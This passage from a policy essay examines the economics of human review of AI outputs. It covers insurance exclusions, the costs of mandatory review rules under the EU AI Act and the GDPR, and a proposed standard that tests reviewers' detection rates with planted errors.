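Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders on maximising their cover, suggests that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruption when an AI system fails. It also suggests that directors' insurance may apply if regulators or investors act against a company for overstating its AI's abilities. General liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses such as a customer's missed rent payment, so the new exclusion matters little to the refund retailer. It would matter more to a firm whose chatbot defames someone or gives advice that leads to an injury.

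The standard exclusion applies when generative AI caused the loss, whether or not anyone reviewed the output, so it neither requires human review nor offers a discount for it. It can still affect checking, because the deployer has to bear the loss itself. Shavell's model suggests that this strengthens the incentive to check when insurers could not have observed care. But a deployer with few assets still has little to lose, and its victims may go unpaid. An insurer that offers explicit AI cover could improve on this by asking how well reviewers catch planted errors and basing the premium on the results.

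### When the required check is out of date

A legal duty to use human review can outlast the reasons for it. In the earlier example, a monitor flags 5% of refunds and a person reviews only those. Counting everyone's losses, the net benefit is $2.42 per refund, compared with $1.35 when a person carefully reviews them all. A law that required careful review of every refund would waste $1.07 on each, or about $1,700 a day at the retailer's volume. The monitor would remain the better choice even if it caught only 46% of errors instead of the assumed 80%. Similarly, a law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would have ruled out the AI-supported arrangement in the MASAI trial.

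This objection applies to some rules more than others. Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy, which leaves room for a person who supervises a monitor, but the two-person rule for identification leaves much less room for that. Article 22 could also block a cheap cascade in lending or hiring, because no person would review the cases that the monitor doesn't flag. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the deployer can rely on applicants to request human review. This costs little, but it finds only the errors that applicants notice and contest.

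Wei You Pan, a field technology chief at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that blanket approval requirements undermine the efficiency of automation. Pan says banks should keep human checkpoints where evidence shows that they catch material problems or change what the agent does. MongoDB has a commercial interest in wider use of agents, but critics of weak oversight also ask for evidence. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works, then obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. The World Economic Forum article calls for a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

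A legislature could turn this into a standard based on measured detection. The deployer would have to show that its people and monitors together catch a set share of planted errors. It could then replace a reviewer with a monitor once the monitor did the job better, but it couldn't replace careful review with approvals given without checking.

A small test would be enough to expose ineffective review. Suppose an inspector plants 20 errors and requires reviewers to catch at least ten. Reviewers with a 70% detection rate would pass 98% of the time, while those with a 13.6% rate would pass about once in 9,000 attempts. Each planted refund costs $2 to prepare and $1.80 to review, so the test costs about $76. Distinguishing a 70% detection rate from a 60% one with 95% confidence would take around 240 planted errors, so the law should probably set a modest threshold rather than a precise one.

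Cheap tests would also make the rule easier to enforce. A retailer that secretly switched from careful review to just clicking through refunds would save 90 cents per refund, or about $526,000 a year. If inspectors caught one such retailer in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $5.3 million to deter the switch. If they tested every retailer, much smaller fines would be enough.

The inspector should supply the planted errors, because a deployer could choose ones that are easy to spot. Liability can complement the test, since a deployer that has to pay for uncaught errors has a reason to look for kinds that inspectors haven't planted.
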